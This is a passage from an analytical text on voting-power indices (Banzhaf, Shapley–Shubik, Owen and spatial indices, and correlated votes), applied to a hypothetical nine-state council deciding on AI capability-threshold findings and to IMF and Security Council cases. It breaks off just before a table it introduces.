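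Only the annexing voter has to benefit from an annexation, and it always does so if the votes it takes over had any power. An alliance has to benefit every member, or some of them will not consent. Felsenthal and Machover prove that a member's influence over the final result is a product:

member's influence = (its Banzhaf measure inside the bloc) × (the bloc's Banzhaf measure in the council)

The first factor is the probability that the member decides how the bloc votes, and the second is the probability that the bloc decides the result.

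Take the council with China's bloc already in place. An American-side state that votes separately has an influence of 11/64, or 0.172, and the American bloc as a whole has 5/8. If the bloc supports a finding whenever three of its four members do, each member decides the bloc's vote in 3/8 of cases. Its influence is then 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64, or 0.234, so all four gain. (Felsenthal and Machover give an almost identical example, with the same figures, in which the large opponent has two votes instead of three.)

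The four separate influences add up to more than the bloc's 5/8, but Felsenthal and Machover regard that sum as meaningless. The figures are probabilities of events that can happen together, so they cannot be added like shares of a prize.

The gain depends heavily on the bloc's internal rule. The next table compares several rules, with China's bloc still in place. The last column gives the smallest number of American-side governments that can stop a finding by refusing to support it, even if the other five states support it.

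| What it takes for the American side to support a finding | Influence of Washington | Influence of each ally | Fewest refusals that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance, each state votes separately | 0.172 | 0.172 | 4 |
| Three of the four members | 0.234 | 0.234 | 2 |
| All four members | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1 |
| Three of five internal votes, two of them Washington's | 0.469 | 0.156 | 2 |
| Washington alone decides | 0.625 | 0 | 1 |

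A unanimity rule leaves every member with less than half the influence it would have outside the bloc. Giving Washington a double vote leaves each ally with slightly less influence than it would have with no alliance, though the bloc is as powerful as before. Allies would need a reason other than influence to accept that rule.

The last column matters more for threshold findings. Without an alliance, all four American-side states have to refuse to block a finding that the other five support. With a three-of-four rule, two reluctant governments are enough, because all four members must then vote against the finding, even if the other two are convinced that the system has crossed the threshold. An alliance can therefore block a finding that most of the council, and half of the alliance, would accept.

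The internal rule also affects outsiders. If every government is equally likely to favour or oppose a finding, the American bloc under a three-of-four rule votes yes only five times in sixteen. China's side can respond by forming its own bloc, in which two of three members decide. This raises each member's influence from 0.078 to 0.117, still below the 0.219 each had before either bloc formed. Each American-side state ends at 0.234 and each unaligned state at 0.078. As with the Shapley–Shubik figures, both sides gain by forming a bloc, but only the American side ends up with more influence than it had at the start.

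Some blocs cannot increase every member's influence, whatever internal voting rule they adopt. Felsenthal and Machover prove that this is true of every alliance of two. They also show that in the European Union's Council of Ministers, when it had fifteen members, a bloc of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would have had a Banzhaf measure of 0.1975, slightly more than the sum of their separate measures. But at least one of the three would have lost influence under any internal rule.

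In their Mediterranean example, by contrast, every member could gain influence by joining the bloc. Garrett and Tsebelis had asked why Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece would form one, since their combined share of voting power would fall. Felsenthal and Machover replied that Garrett and Tsebelis had confused shares with influence. If any three of the four could decide the bloc's vote, each country would have an influence of 0.133, compared with 0.113 for Italy, 0.093 for Spain, and 0.059 each for Portugal and Greece when they voted separately.

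### Leaders and followers

An alliance can also have no internal vote, because the smaller members do what the largest one does. Leech and Leech write in *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions* that smaller countries in the IMF tend to follow the American lead, so the United States has much more power in practice than its votes suggest. They leave this tendency out of their calculations.

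In 1982, C. Hoede and R. Bakker proposed a model that can represent such behaviour. Each member starts with an inclination to vote yes or no. An influence function then turns the inclinations of all the members into actual votes, and the voting rule turns those votes into a decision. In a later, generalised form of their index, a member's power is

P(finding adopted | member inclined to yes) − P(finding adopted | member inclined to no)

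where every combination of inclinations is equally likely. If nobody influences anybody, this is the ordinary Banzhaf measure. If America's allies always copy Washington and China's allies always copy Beijing, Washington has 0.625, Beijing 0.375, each unaligned state 0.125 and the five followers zero. An ally's vote still counts towards the six, but its own opinion has no effect on the result.

The influence function can also describe weaker pressure. Suppose each of three American allies gives way only when Washington and both of the other allies disagree with it. If inclinations are independent and evenly split, all four states refuse one time in four, compared with one in sixteen for independent votes and one in two for a full bloc. Pressure can therefore make blocking more common even if no ally would give way to Washington alone.

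Xingwei Hu and Lloyd Shapley took a different approach in 2003 and modelled who can command whom. For each member, they list the groups that can order it to act or permit it to do so. The Shapley–Shubik index, applied to that list, gives every member's share of control over the decision. Authority in the whole organisation then satisfies

πⱼ = Σ πᵢ Pᵢⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is j's share of control over i, and the πs add up to 1. A member has authority if it has control over members who themselves have authority.

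Suppose each American ally needs Washington's approval for its vote, while Washington needs nobody's. The equation then gives Washington all the authority, even though each ally has half the control over its own vote. Because no other country's vote depends on an ally, the equation sets the ally's authority equal to half of that same authority, so it must be zero.

The result changes if Washington also needs the consent of at least one ally, perhaps because it wants to avoid acting alone. Washington then has 3/4 of the control over its own vote and each ally has 1/12. Solving the equation gives Washington an authority of 2/3 and each ally 1/9. If they divided the bloc's Owen value of 7/12 in those proportions, Washington would have 0.389 and each ally 0.065. An ally that left the bloc would have 0.100, so it would have less voting power if it stayed.

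Any of these models can produce a record of four states that always vote alike, but so can four governments that draw the same conclusion from the same evidence without influencing one another. The difference matters to anyone trying to overcome a block. If five states support the finding and the other four have each decided independently to refuse, persuading any one of the four is enough. If three of the four are following Washington, persuading one of those three achieves nothing, and the way to overcome the block is to persuade Washington, which brings all four votes.

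To tell whether an ally followed the leader or simply agreed with it, we would need evidence of what the ally wanted before it knew the leader's position. For a threshold finding, this could come from a technical assessment that the ally's own experts published before the vote. If the experts concluded that a system had crossed the threshold and their government then voted no along with Washington, Washington's influence might explain the vote, but so might the government's fear for its own AI industry.

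A sudden change in the leader's position gives better evidence, especially if it follows an election rather than a new technical result. Allies that change their votes soon afterwards, with no new evidence of their own, are probably following the leader. Votes in which the leader abstains or has not announced a position are useful too, since followers should then split more often. The order in which states announce positions is weaker evidence. A leader may speak first because others wait for it, but a small ally may also speak first because the leader asked it to.

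### Blocs in the International Monetary Fund

The most detailed studies of voting blocs among states are of the IMF, partly because its rules create such blocs. Its Executive Board had 24 directors when Leech and Leech studied it, using voting weights from 2003. Eight member countries each had their own director. The rest were grouped into sixteen constituencies, each of which elected one director. That director had to cast all the constituency's votes the same way, even when its members disagreed.

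Leech and Leech asked how much power each country would have if constituencies decided their positions by majority vote. They multiplied a country's Banzhaf measure inside its constituency by the constituency's measure on the Board, as in the formula for an alliance. They considered only ordinary decisions, which need half the votes, and compared the results with each country's power on the Board of Governors, where every country votes for itself.

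Forty-one countries, or 22 percent of the membership, would have had no power. Most shared a constituency with a country that held a majority of the constituency's votes (Italy, Canada, Switzerland, Brazil or India). Estonia, for example, had no power even though no country in the Nordic–Baltic group held a majority, because the other seven members' votes could never divide closely enough for Estonia's 902 votes to change the result.

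Belgium gained the most power. Its measure rose from 0.076 among the governors to 0.136 under the two-stage system, because it had great influence within a group whose combined votes exceeded those of France or the United Kingdom. The American measure fell from 0.763 to 0.646, though the United States still had by far the most power.

Leech and Leech rightly call these scenarios stylised, since constituencies normally reach their positions without a formal vote, and the director decides what to do if members disagree. Several commentators have observed that directors tend to put their own country first, and when they do, the constituency is closer to an annexation than to an alliance.

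Countries' moves between constituencies also offer some evidence about why states join blocs. Brandner and Grech (2009) recount in *EU Representation at the IMF* that in 1978 Spain left a group chaired by Italy for one in which it could take turns as chair with Mexico and Venezuela. Poland left the same group for Switzerland's, where it could hold the post of alternate director. Both governments seem to have cared at least as much about their position inside the bloc as about its share of the votes.

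Strand and Rapkin simulated what would happen if members formed new regional blocs on the Executive Board. They assumed existing voting weights and a simple majority, and measured power with the Banzhaf, Johnston and Shapley–Shubik indices. The United States kept the most power in almost every scenario. A European bloc could overtake it, unless the United States formed an Asia-Pacific bloc. Japan, China and other Asian countries could not form a bloc more powerful than the United States.

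In 2009 the European Union's 27 members together held 32.1 percent of the votes, almost twice the American 16.8 percent, but they were spread over ten constituencies. Brandner and Grech hypothetically regrouped them into two, one for countries that used the euro and one for the rest. Under this arrangement, both the United States and the euro group would have had more power on the Executive Board than their share of the votes.

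Not every European government would have gained. Brandner and Grech also calculated power in the Board of Governors assuming that each group settled its position using the voting weights of the EU Council. Smaller countries then tended to gain power and most larger ones to lose it, so the countries with the most votes to contribute had the least reason to join. An earlier study by Leech and Leech merged either the twelve euro countries or all 25 EU members of the time into one bloc. Petróczy (2025), however, summarises that study in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* as finding that every EU member could potentially benefit, depending on the internal voting system.

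Europe also faced a legal obstacle. The IMF's five largest members, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, had to appoint their own directors and could not join a constituency. Changing that rule required three-fifths of the members and 85 percent of the votes, so Europe could not have merged its seats without American consent. A state with a veto over the rules can block the formation of a rival bloc as well as the decisions that bloc might support.

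More recent weights show a larger China but no comparable rival to the United States. Petróczy calculated Banzhaf indices for the 191 members of the Board of Governors, rescaled so that they add up to 100 percent:

| | United States | Japan | China | Germany | India | Russia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 5.31% | 2.63% | 2.59% | 2.22% |
| Share of power, 50% threshold | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 4.84% | 2.43% | 2.39% | 2.05% |
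| Share of power, 85% threshold | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.73% | 2.72% | 2.59% |

Petróczy repeated the calculation for every threshold from 50 to 87 percent. Power matches votes most closely at 58 or 60 percent, depending on how the gap is measured. At 58 percent the United States would have 16.94 percent of the power, close to its share of the votes. The calculation assumes that all 191 members vote independently, so a different threshold might give the closest match if many of them voted in blocs.

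Only the United States has enough votes for a veto, although the bottom row gives it and China equal power. If China, India, Russia and Brazil voted as one, they would have 13.52 percent of the votes, about 1.5 points short of a veto.

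## Spatial indices: power from the positions states hold

China, India, Russia and Brazil could vote together on one IMF question and split on the next. A list of fixed blocs cannot describe such a group, so spatial indices instead place each state at an ideal point, its position on one or more policy dimensions. Analysts usually infer ideal points from states' past votes.

Guillermo Owen published the first index of this kind in 1971. Shapley (1977), in *A Comparison of Power Indices and a Nonsymmetric Generalization*, developed a slightly different form, which most analysts use and call the Shapley–Owen or Owen–Shapley index. As in the Shapley–Shubik index, members join a coalition one at a time and the pivotal member gets the credit, but the members' positions on the map determine how often each order occurs.

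### From positions to orders

Owen treated a proposal as a point on the map. The nearest state joins first, the next nearest follows, and proposals can appear anywhere. Ono and Muto (1997), in *Party Power in the House of Councilors in Japan*, illustrate this with a liberal, a centrist and a conservative on one line. A proposal far to the left attracts the liberal first and the conservative last, and one far to the right attracts them in the reverse order. The centrist joins first only if the proposal lies in a short stretch near the middle. On an infinite line that stretch is negligible, so in practice only two orders occur, each with probability one half.

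Owen's method needs a map with one dimension fewer than the number of voters, which would be eight for the model council. Shapley avoided this by treating a proposal as a direction. Draw an arrow across the map and measure how far along it each state lies. The state furthest along is the keenest and joins first. In a two-dimensional map, with all directions equally likely, the index is

φᵢ = (total angle of the directions in which i is pivotal) / 360°

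*The Owen and Shapley spatial power indices* (Martin, Nganmeni and Tchantcho, 2017) shows that a generalised form of Owen's method gives Shapley's index if a proposal can be any point in the space.

When three states decide by majority, the second to join is always pivotal. A state is second when the line through it at right angles to the arrow separates the other two, which means the line cuts through the triangle the three states form. The state's power is therefore its angle in the triangle divided by 180 degrees. Angles of 120, 35 and 25 degrees give 0.667, 0.194 and 0.139, although each state has one vote and a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. The state with the widest angle lies most nearly between the other two. If it moved onto the line between them, it would be pivotal in every direction and have all the power.

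The result reverses if the decision has to be unanimous. The last state to join is then pivotal, and each state's power is 180 degrees minus its angle, divided by 360 degrees. The same three states get 0.167, 0.403 and 0.431, because the one in the middle is rarely the last to join.

### The council on one line

If the nine council members are arranged on a line from the United States through its three allies, the two unaligned states and China's two allies to China, support for a finding can start at either end. The sixth state to join is the unaligned state nearer China if support starts at the American end, and the least committed American ally if it starts at the Chinese end. Each of these two states has an index of 0.5, and the other seven, including both great powers, have zero.

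The Owen values were very different, at 0.583 for the American bloc and 0.25 for China's. The splitting of the blocs along the line does not fully explain the difference. Even if the four American-side states shared one position and the three Chinese-side states shared another, the American side would still have 0.5, the unaligned state nearer China would have 0.5, and China's side would have zero. Under the Owen value, China's bloc is pivotal when it arrives after the American bloc but before at least one unaligned state. This order never occurs on the line, because both unaligned states lie between the two camps.

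The Owen value estimates what a bloc's support is worth when the bloc could join with any partner, while the one-line index identifies the government whose decision settles the vote, given which governments are likely to be keen and which reluctant.

That makes the index useful for studying blocking, as long as readers don't take a score of zero to mean that a state can't help block a finding. Four refusals block a finding. If the United States leads the opposition, its two closest allies are the next most reluctant, and its least committed ally decides whether there is a fourth refusal. If China leads, it needs both of its allies and the unaligned state nearer to it. The United States' zero means that the success of its opposition depends on another state. Supporters of a finding that the United States opposes should therefore concentrate on its least committed ally, which scores 0.5.

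A different rule for the same line gives a less extreme result. In *Spectrum value for coalitional games*, Álvarez-Mozos, Hellman and Winter (2013) let a coalition start with any member, but each new member must be next to one who has already joined. The council's members can then join in 256 possible orders instead of two. China's side gets 7/16 of the power, mostly through its two allies, and the American side gets 8/16. The unaligned state nearer the United States gets none. It is the middle member of nine, so any five neighbours in a row include it, and it has always joined before the deciding sixth vote.

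Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues also show that power shifts outwards along the line as the required majority rises. With a simple majority, the strongest members are about halfway between the centre and the ends, while under unanimity the two members at the ends have all the power. Power measured by the one-line Shapley–Owen index also shifts outwards. The middle member of the council would have an index of 1 if five votes were needed, but the United States and China would have 0.5 each if nine were needed.

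### Adding a second dimension

A map of states' positions on a finding can use two dimensions, one for how close each state is to Washington or Beijing and one for how readily it would accept a halt. The second dimension is useful because the United States and China might both resist a halt to protect their large AI industries. A single line between Washington and Beijing would place them at opposite ends and could not show this agreement.

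The positions in the table are invented. The first coordinate runs from −4 (aligned with the United States) to 4 (aligned with China), and the second is higher for states more willing to accept a halt. The last column comes from turning the arrow through a full circle and recording which state is sixth in each direction.

| | Position | Owen value | One line | Spectrum value | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
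| United States | (−4, −3) | 0.146 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| Closest US ally | (−3, 1) | 0.146 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.079 |
| Second US ally | (−2, 2) | 0.146 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.075 |
| Least committed US ally | (−1, 0) | 0.146 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.242 |
| Unaligned, nearer US | (0, 3) | 0.083 | 0 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Unaligned, nearer China | (1, 1) | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.357 |
| Least committed Chinese ally | (2, 2) | 0.083 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.077 |
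| Closest Chinese ally | (3, 0) | 0.083 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.040 |
| China | (4, −3) | 0.083 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.033 |

Every state now has some power, but the two that shared all of it on the line still have 60 percent. The great powers gain little. On a proposal that concerns only willingness to halt, they are the last two to join, and the other seven states on the council can adopt the finding without them. To block it, Washington and Beijing would need two more states to refuse, so their shared interest is not enough unless their allies follow them.

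The same method works in three or more dimensions. The arrow then moves over a sphere, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and a state's index is the share of the surface where that state is pivotal. *The Owen–Shapley Spatial Power Index in Three-Dimensional Space* studies the three-dimensional case.

Unequal votes are also easy to include. Godfrey's *Computation of the Shapley-Owen Power Index in Two Dimensions* rotates a line in small steps, projects the states onto it and adds up their votes from one end until they reach the quota. With an odd number of equal votes and a simple majority, half a turn is enough, because the median state is the same from either end. With a higher quota, each line has two pivots, one counting from each end. Godfrey's program divides power equally among states at the same position, but he leaves open how to divide it if they have different numbers of votes.

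### The strong point

The index also has a use in predicting compromises. Multiply each state's position by its index and add up the results:

S = Σ φᵢPᵢ

This weighted average is called the centre of power. Owen and Shapley (1989) proved in *Optimal location of candidates in ideological space* that, under very general conditions, it coincides with the strong point, the position at which a candidate in a two-party election is least likely to lose. In the triangle with angles of 120, 35 and 25 degrees, the strong point is a weighted average of the three states' positions, with two-thirds of the weight on the first state's.

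The proof relies on what spatial theorists call a win set, the set of alternatives that a majority prefers to a given proposal. If every state prefers whatever is closer to its ideal point, the win set of a proposal at distance d from the strong point has the area

A(d) = A(0) + πd²

where A(0) is the area for the strong point itself. Feld, Godfrey and Grofman (2014), in *The Shapley–Owen Value and the Strength of Small Winsets*, argue that committees tend to settle near the strong point because members have trouble finding anything there that a majority would like better. They support this with experiments on five-person committees, in which final outcomes were more likely to have small win sets than large ones.

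For an AI agreement, this theory fits negotiations over the text better than votes on a finding. Delegates can move a draft definition of a dangerous capability, or the length of a halt, in any direction, but they can only vote yes or no on a finding. The area formula also assumes simple majority rule. With six of nine votes required, many more drafts would survive a challenge.

Distance from the centre limits a state's power under majority rule. Feld and Grofman proved a bound that uses the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no majority on either side. If the yolk has radius r and a state is at distance d from its centre, then

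φᵢ ≤ (2/π) arcsin(r/d)

A state four radii away can have an index of at most 0.16. This limit applies when each state has one equal vote among many. The result is completely different if some states have vetoes.

### The Security Council and the IMF

The UN Security Council has five permanent members with vetoes and ten elected members. Godfrey represents its rule for substantive decisions by giving each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, with a quota of 39. If one permanent member refuses, the other 14 members have only 38 votes.

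He first put the permanent members at the corners of a regular pentagon, where each had an index of 0.20. He then moved Britain further out, to a corner of the map. Its index almost doubled, mainly at the expense of the United States and, to a lesser degree, France. Britain gained because when every permanent member has to agree, the most reluctant one is often pivotal, and an outlying state is the most reluctant in more directions. Under majority rule, the same move would normally reduce a state's power.

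On any line there are two pivots, and a status quo between them survives. Godfrey concludes that the Council can therefore act mainly when events have pushed the status quo far outside the range of positions its permanent members hold, as in a crisis. He invented the positions in his calculation, so it illustrates the rule and does not measure anyone's actual power. It still implies that treaty drafts giving the United States and China a veto over pauses would reward each of them for taking a harder line than the other.

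For the IMF, Godfrey modelled simple-majority decisions by the 24 directors of the Executive Board. He placed them on two dimensions, "free trade" and "easy money", with the help of business surveys from the World Economic Forum. The American director had 17 percent of the votes, more than twice as many as any other director, but did not have the highest index because the American position was too far from the others. The highest indices belonged to directors who represented groups of countries.

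Godfrey then changed one thing at a time:

- Moving the United States to the strong point gave it nearly all the power.
- Moving Britain there instead gave Britain only about a quarter, and shifted the strong point towards the United States.
- Cutting the American share of the votes to 12.5 percent, with the positions unchanged, left its index exactly the same.
- Transferring a further half a percentage point each to India and China, half of the total from the United States and the rest from Japan and Germany, helped India but left China at zero.

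In this model, position matters more than votes. The data are too weak to show that the same is true of the real IMF. For example, the "easy money" scale comes from a survey question about how easily businesses in a country can get a bank loan without collateral. That is a poor guide to how the country's director would vote on lending to other governments. Godfrey claims only that the map is plausible. He also notes that a state with enough votes for a veto keeps it whatever positions the other states hold.

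He had better data for the United States Congress. He compared each member's index with the number of lobbying groups, out of 21, that tried to influence that member during the 1993 health care debate. If lobbyists look for pivotal members, members with higher indices should attract more groups. The correlation was 0.54 in the House Ways and Means Committee, 0.51 in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and only 0.23 in the Senate Finance Committee. Jim Slattery, the member most groups targeted in Energy and Commerce, had an index of zero. Lobbyists ignored Senator David Durenberger, who had the second-highest index on the Finance Committee but was not up for re-election. The index seems to capture part of what experienced observers look for, but it misses a good deal.

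### Which issues arise, and on what map

The index assumes that proposals are equally likely to point in any direction. Real agendas are usually narrower. Ono and Muto found this in the upper house of the Japanese parliament between 1989 and 1992, when the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had lost its majority. They estimated the positions of the six largest parties from 133 non-unanimous votes. In 85 of them, only the Communists were opposed.

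The table gives their results, first with random directions and then with the directions of the bills on which the parties actually voted.

| | LDP | Social Democrats | Komeito | Communists | Democratic Socialists | Rengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats (127 needed) | 109 | 74 | 21 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.567 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Random, 1 dimension | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
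| Random, 2 dimensions | 0.155 | 0.032 | 0.211 | 0.144 | 0.458 | 0 |
| Actual, 1 dimension | 0 | 0 | 0.932 | 0 | 0.068 | 0 |
| Actual, 2 dimensions | 0.639 | 0 | 0.293 | 0 | 0.068 | 0 |
| Actual, 5 dimensions | 0.511 | 0.166 | 0.202 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.072 |

With random directions on one line, two small parties in the middle share all the power, as two members of the model council do. Ono and Muto reject this result because nobody would believe that the largest party was powerless. They prefer the last row because it agrees with what observers of Japanese politics generally thought, so that agreement is weak evidence that the method works elsewhere.

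Other researchers have also corrected for a narrow agenda. As Ono and Muto recount, Frank and Shapley studied the US Supreme Court by stretching the map until the observed cases pointed evenly in all directions, then moving the justices to match. Rabinowitz and Macdonald found that every presidential election after 1964 pointed within the same 90 degrees, and drew random directions only from that range. The software package *sov* automates calculations based on actual votes and allows for supermajorities. In one of its examples, a central voter among five is pivotal in all three votes under majority rule, but in none when a decision needs four of the five.

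The choice of directions would strongly affect the council's indices. Suppose states nearer China are quicker to support findings against American systems and slower to support findings against Chinese ones. If three-quarters of the findings concerned American systems, the least committed American ally would have an index of 0.75 and the unaligned state nearer China would have 0.25. Whoever chose which systems to test would therefore influence which government held the deciding vote. Random directions make more sense for a charter drafter who cannot predict what the council will consider.

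The number of dimensions is harder to settle. Two dimensions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the Japanese votes, which would normally be enough for a good map. Yet with actual directions, the Social Democrats' index went from zero in two dimensions to 0.135 in three, 0.007 in four and 0.166 in five. A map can summarise votes well and still misplace the pivot, because the pivot depends on small differences between neighbours. *Deegan-Packel & Johnston spatial power indices and characterizations* (Soh Voutsa 2020) avoids reducing the number of dimensions by working directly from the distances between members, and treats coalitions of close neighbours as more likely to form. Its indices depend instead on the choice of how quickly that likelihood falls with distance.

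Small errors in position can also change states' power a lot. If the unaligned state nearer China moved just past China's least committed ally on the line, it would lose its entire 0.5 to that ally. But China could move ten times as far away without changing anyone's power. *Probabilistic Owen-Shapley spatial power indices* (Albizuri and Goikoetxea, 2022) includes this among the axioms for a wider family of indices, stating that a state's power stays the same if another state moves straight towards it or away from it without passing it.

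Benati and Vittucci Marzetti (2013), in *Probabilistic spatial power indexes*, regard this sensitivity to location as one of the method's two main limitations, along with the concentration of power in too few members. As *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (2018) reports, they trace the concentration to the index's certainty about how states will behave, which rules out almost every order of joining. Their solution is to add a random term to each state's support for a proposal:

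support of state i = u · Pᵢ + εᵢ

Here u is the direction of the proposal, and εᵢ is a random term for whatever state i's position does not predict, such as an election at home or doubt about one piece of evidence. Without the random term, this is the Shapley–Owen index. As the term grows, states with similar positions swap places in the ordering more often, and the results approach the Shapley–Shubik index, which gives each council member 1/9.

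The random term makes the index less fragile, but the analyst has to choose its size. If it is small, the least committed American ally and the unaligned state nearer China remain far more powerful than the rest. The analyst would have to estimate the right size from how often states with similar positions have voted differently.

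## Correlated votes: from full blocs to partial alignment

Giving a probability to every possible pattern of votes describes which states tend to vote alike more directly than fixed blocs or maps of positions do. The model council has 512 patterns, and an alliance of any strength, from none to a perfect bloc, is one way of distributing probability across them.

### A probability for every pattern

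Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, measure power from two inputs, the voting rule and a probability distribution over the patterns of votes. A member's power is the total probability of the patterns in which it is decisive. Adapted from *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), the formula is

Φᵢ = Σ p(S), over winning S that would lose without i, + Σ p(S), over losing S that would win with i

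where S is the set of members that vote yes and p(S) is the probability of that pattern. For any state on the council, the sums cover 56 patterns with six yes votes including its own, and 56 with five yes votes that all come from others.

If the states vote independently and at even odds, every pattern has probability 1/512, and the formula gives 112/512 = 0.219, the Banzhaf measure. With perfect blocs, only the sixteen patterns that keep both camps together can occur, each with probability 1/16. The American bloc then decides the result in 5/8 of cases, as in the quotient game. The United States alone is decisive in only two of the sixteen patterns, a probability of 0.125, because the formula holds its allies' votes fixed when its own vote changes.

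Under partial alignment, voting patterns that split an alliance are possible, unlike with perfect blocs, but less likely than if its members voted independently. It is hard to assign probabilities to all 512 patterns without guessing each one separately.

### Shared leanings and pairwise correlations

One solution is to assume a common influence on every vote. Kirsch's *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* describes a "common belief" that leans for or against each proposal. The leaning is a number Z between −1 and 1. Given Z, each voter independently votes yes with probability (1 + Z)/2. Kirsch had in mind citizens influenced by a church or an ideology, but Z could also stand for a common shock to governments, such as a widely reported AI accident just before a vote.

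The correlation between any two votes in this model is the average value of Z². If Z is always zero, the votes are independent. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the correlation is 1/3, and a member's probability of being decisive is its Shapley–Shubik index. Every number of yes votes from zero to nine is then equally likely, so the council adopts a finding 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent when votes are independent. All four American-side states refuse together one time in five, compared with one in sixteen for independent votes. Any other four states are just as likely to refuse together, because the shock affects every member equally and favors no alliance.

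Kirsch's other model has voters influence one another directly. Each pattern's probability is proportional to

exp[ J × (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (n − 1) ]

where J is the strength of the pull towards agreement. In a large population, J = 1 is a tipping point. Below it, votes come out almost evenly split, and above it, the population swings heavily to one side. Nine states are too few for a sharp change, but at J = 1 the council would already be unanimous, one way or the other, about 20 percent of the time. With independent votes it would be unanimous once in 256.

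Neither model can represent a council where some pairs of states are closer than others. For that, the natural input is a correlation coefficient for each pair, which is 0 if their votes are unrelated and 1 if they always vote alike. Kaniovski (2013), in *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*, uses a formula from the statistician R. R. Bahadur, which multiplies a pattern's probability under independence, p₀(S), by a correction:

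p(S) = p₀(S) × (1 + Σ cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …)

Here cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the votes of members i and j, and later terms cover correlations among three or more members. When each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, z is 1 for a yes vote and −1 for a no vote, so a positive correlation raises the probability of voting patterns in which the two members agree.

Kaniovski considers three voters who decide by majority and each vote yes 75 percent of the time. Raising every pairwise correlation from 0 to 0.2 increases the probability of three yes votes from 0.422 to 0.506, and the probability of three no votes from 0.016 to 0.044. Two-to-one splits become rarer, so each voter's probability of being decisive falls from 0.376 to 0.300.

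With even odds and all later terms set to zero, raising the correlation between every pair of council members from 0 to 0.2 increases the probability of a finding from 25.4 to 45.1 percent. Each state is then decisive in 13.1 percent of cases instead of 21.9. Above a correlation of 0.25, this shortcut gives some voting patterns negative probabilities, so it cannot describe a council in which every pair is closely aligned.

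### Why pairwise figures are not enough

Setting the later terms to zero is an extra assumption, and a major one. The nine yes-rates and 36 pairwise correlations provide only 45 of the 511 numbers needed to specify a full distribution over the council's voting patterns.

Alliances with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how likely they are to form a blocking coalition. Suppose each of three allies refuses half the time and no pair is correlated. If the three are fully independent, all of them refuse one time in eight. But all three refuse one time in four if the number of refusals is always odd, and never if it is always even.

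Kaniovski's *Voting power as a probability when votes are not independent* suggests two ways to handle the gap. An analyst can choose the distribution closest to independence among those that fit the data, or can report the lowest and highest power that the data allow. The second is more cautious, but the range can be wide. With even odds and a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, the council could adopt a finding anywhere from 10 to 72 percent of the time. The low figure arises when the council often has exactly five yes votes, and the high figure when it often has exactly six.

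Kaniovski and Das (2015), in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation*, examined how inaccurate the standard indices are when votes are correlated. They simulated every possible voting game with up to six players. When correlations were positive, both the Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index tended to overstate how often a member is decisive, but the Shapley–Shubik index was usually closer. For six players, Kaniovski reports an average overstatement of 0.154 for Banzhaf and 0.034 for Shapley–Shubik. The council fits this pattern, since its Shapley–Shubik index of 0.111 is closer to 0.131 than its Banzhaf measure of 0.219. Kaniovski and Das would use the Banzhaf measure for designing constitutions and the Shapley–Shubik index for bodies already in operation.

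### The evidence against independence

The best-known test of the independence assumption uses elections. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) starts from the prediction that, if voters act independently and at even odds, larger electorates should have closer results in percentage terms. The typical margin should be proportional to n^−0.5, where n is the number of voters, so an electorate four times as large should have half the margin.

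They fitted a curve of the form c·n^α to state results in American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. The best fit was α = −0.16, which is much closer to 0 than to −0.5. An exponent of 0 would mean that size makes no difference. They then did the same for American state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. Every exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and overall the data fitted an exponent of roughly −0.1.

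In a simulation that helps explain the result, Gelman and colleagues took the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifted every year's total to a tie, and grouped the districts at random into artificial states. This removed national and regional swings, and the exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the value expected if votes were independent. In real elections, a recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, and adding more voters does not average that movement away.

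These are mass elections, so they do not show how nine governments would vote. However, *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters* (Klößner and Schmidtchen, 2013) cites studies that also found positively correlated votes in smaller bodies: the supreme courts of the United States and Canada, the EU's Council of Ministers and the United Nations.

Leech had argued that every combination of votes should be treated as equally probable because every voter has the right to vote either way. Gelman and colleagues reply that a model can treat all voters alike and still have their votes correlated, which makes some combinations more likely than others. Kirsch accepts their data but prefers the independence-based rule for constitutions, because correlations can change within a few years while constitutions are meant to last. Since today's alignments may not last but some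 alignments will exist, a drafter of an AI agreement could test a voting rule against several plausible sets of them.

### When Washington refuses

Suppose a system has crossed a threshold and the evidence is strong, but the United States votes no. Each of the five states outside its alliance votes yes with probability 0.9. Each of its three allies copies the United States with probability c, and otherwise judges the evidence for itself and votes yes with probability 0.9. All these choices are independent. Jury theorists have long used similar models, in which members sometimes follow an "opinion leader".

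Take c = 0.5. Each ally then votes yes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With Washington opposed, six of the other eight states have to vote yes, which can happen in three ways:

- All five non-allies vote yes (probability 0.5905) and so does at least one ally (0.8336), which gives 0.4922.
- Exactly four non-allies vote yes (0.3281) and so do at least two allies (0.4253), which gives 0.1395.
- Exactly three non-allies vote yes (0.0729) and so do all three allies (0.0911), which gives 0.0066.

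The total is 0.638. The table gives the probability that the finding passes for other values of c, and for the equivalent case in which China refuses and its two allies may copy its vote.

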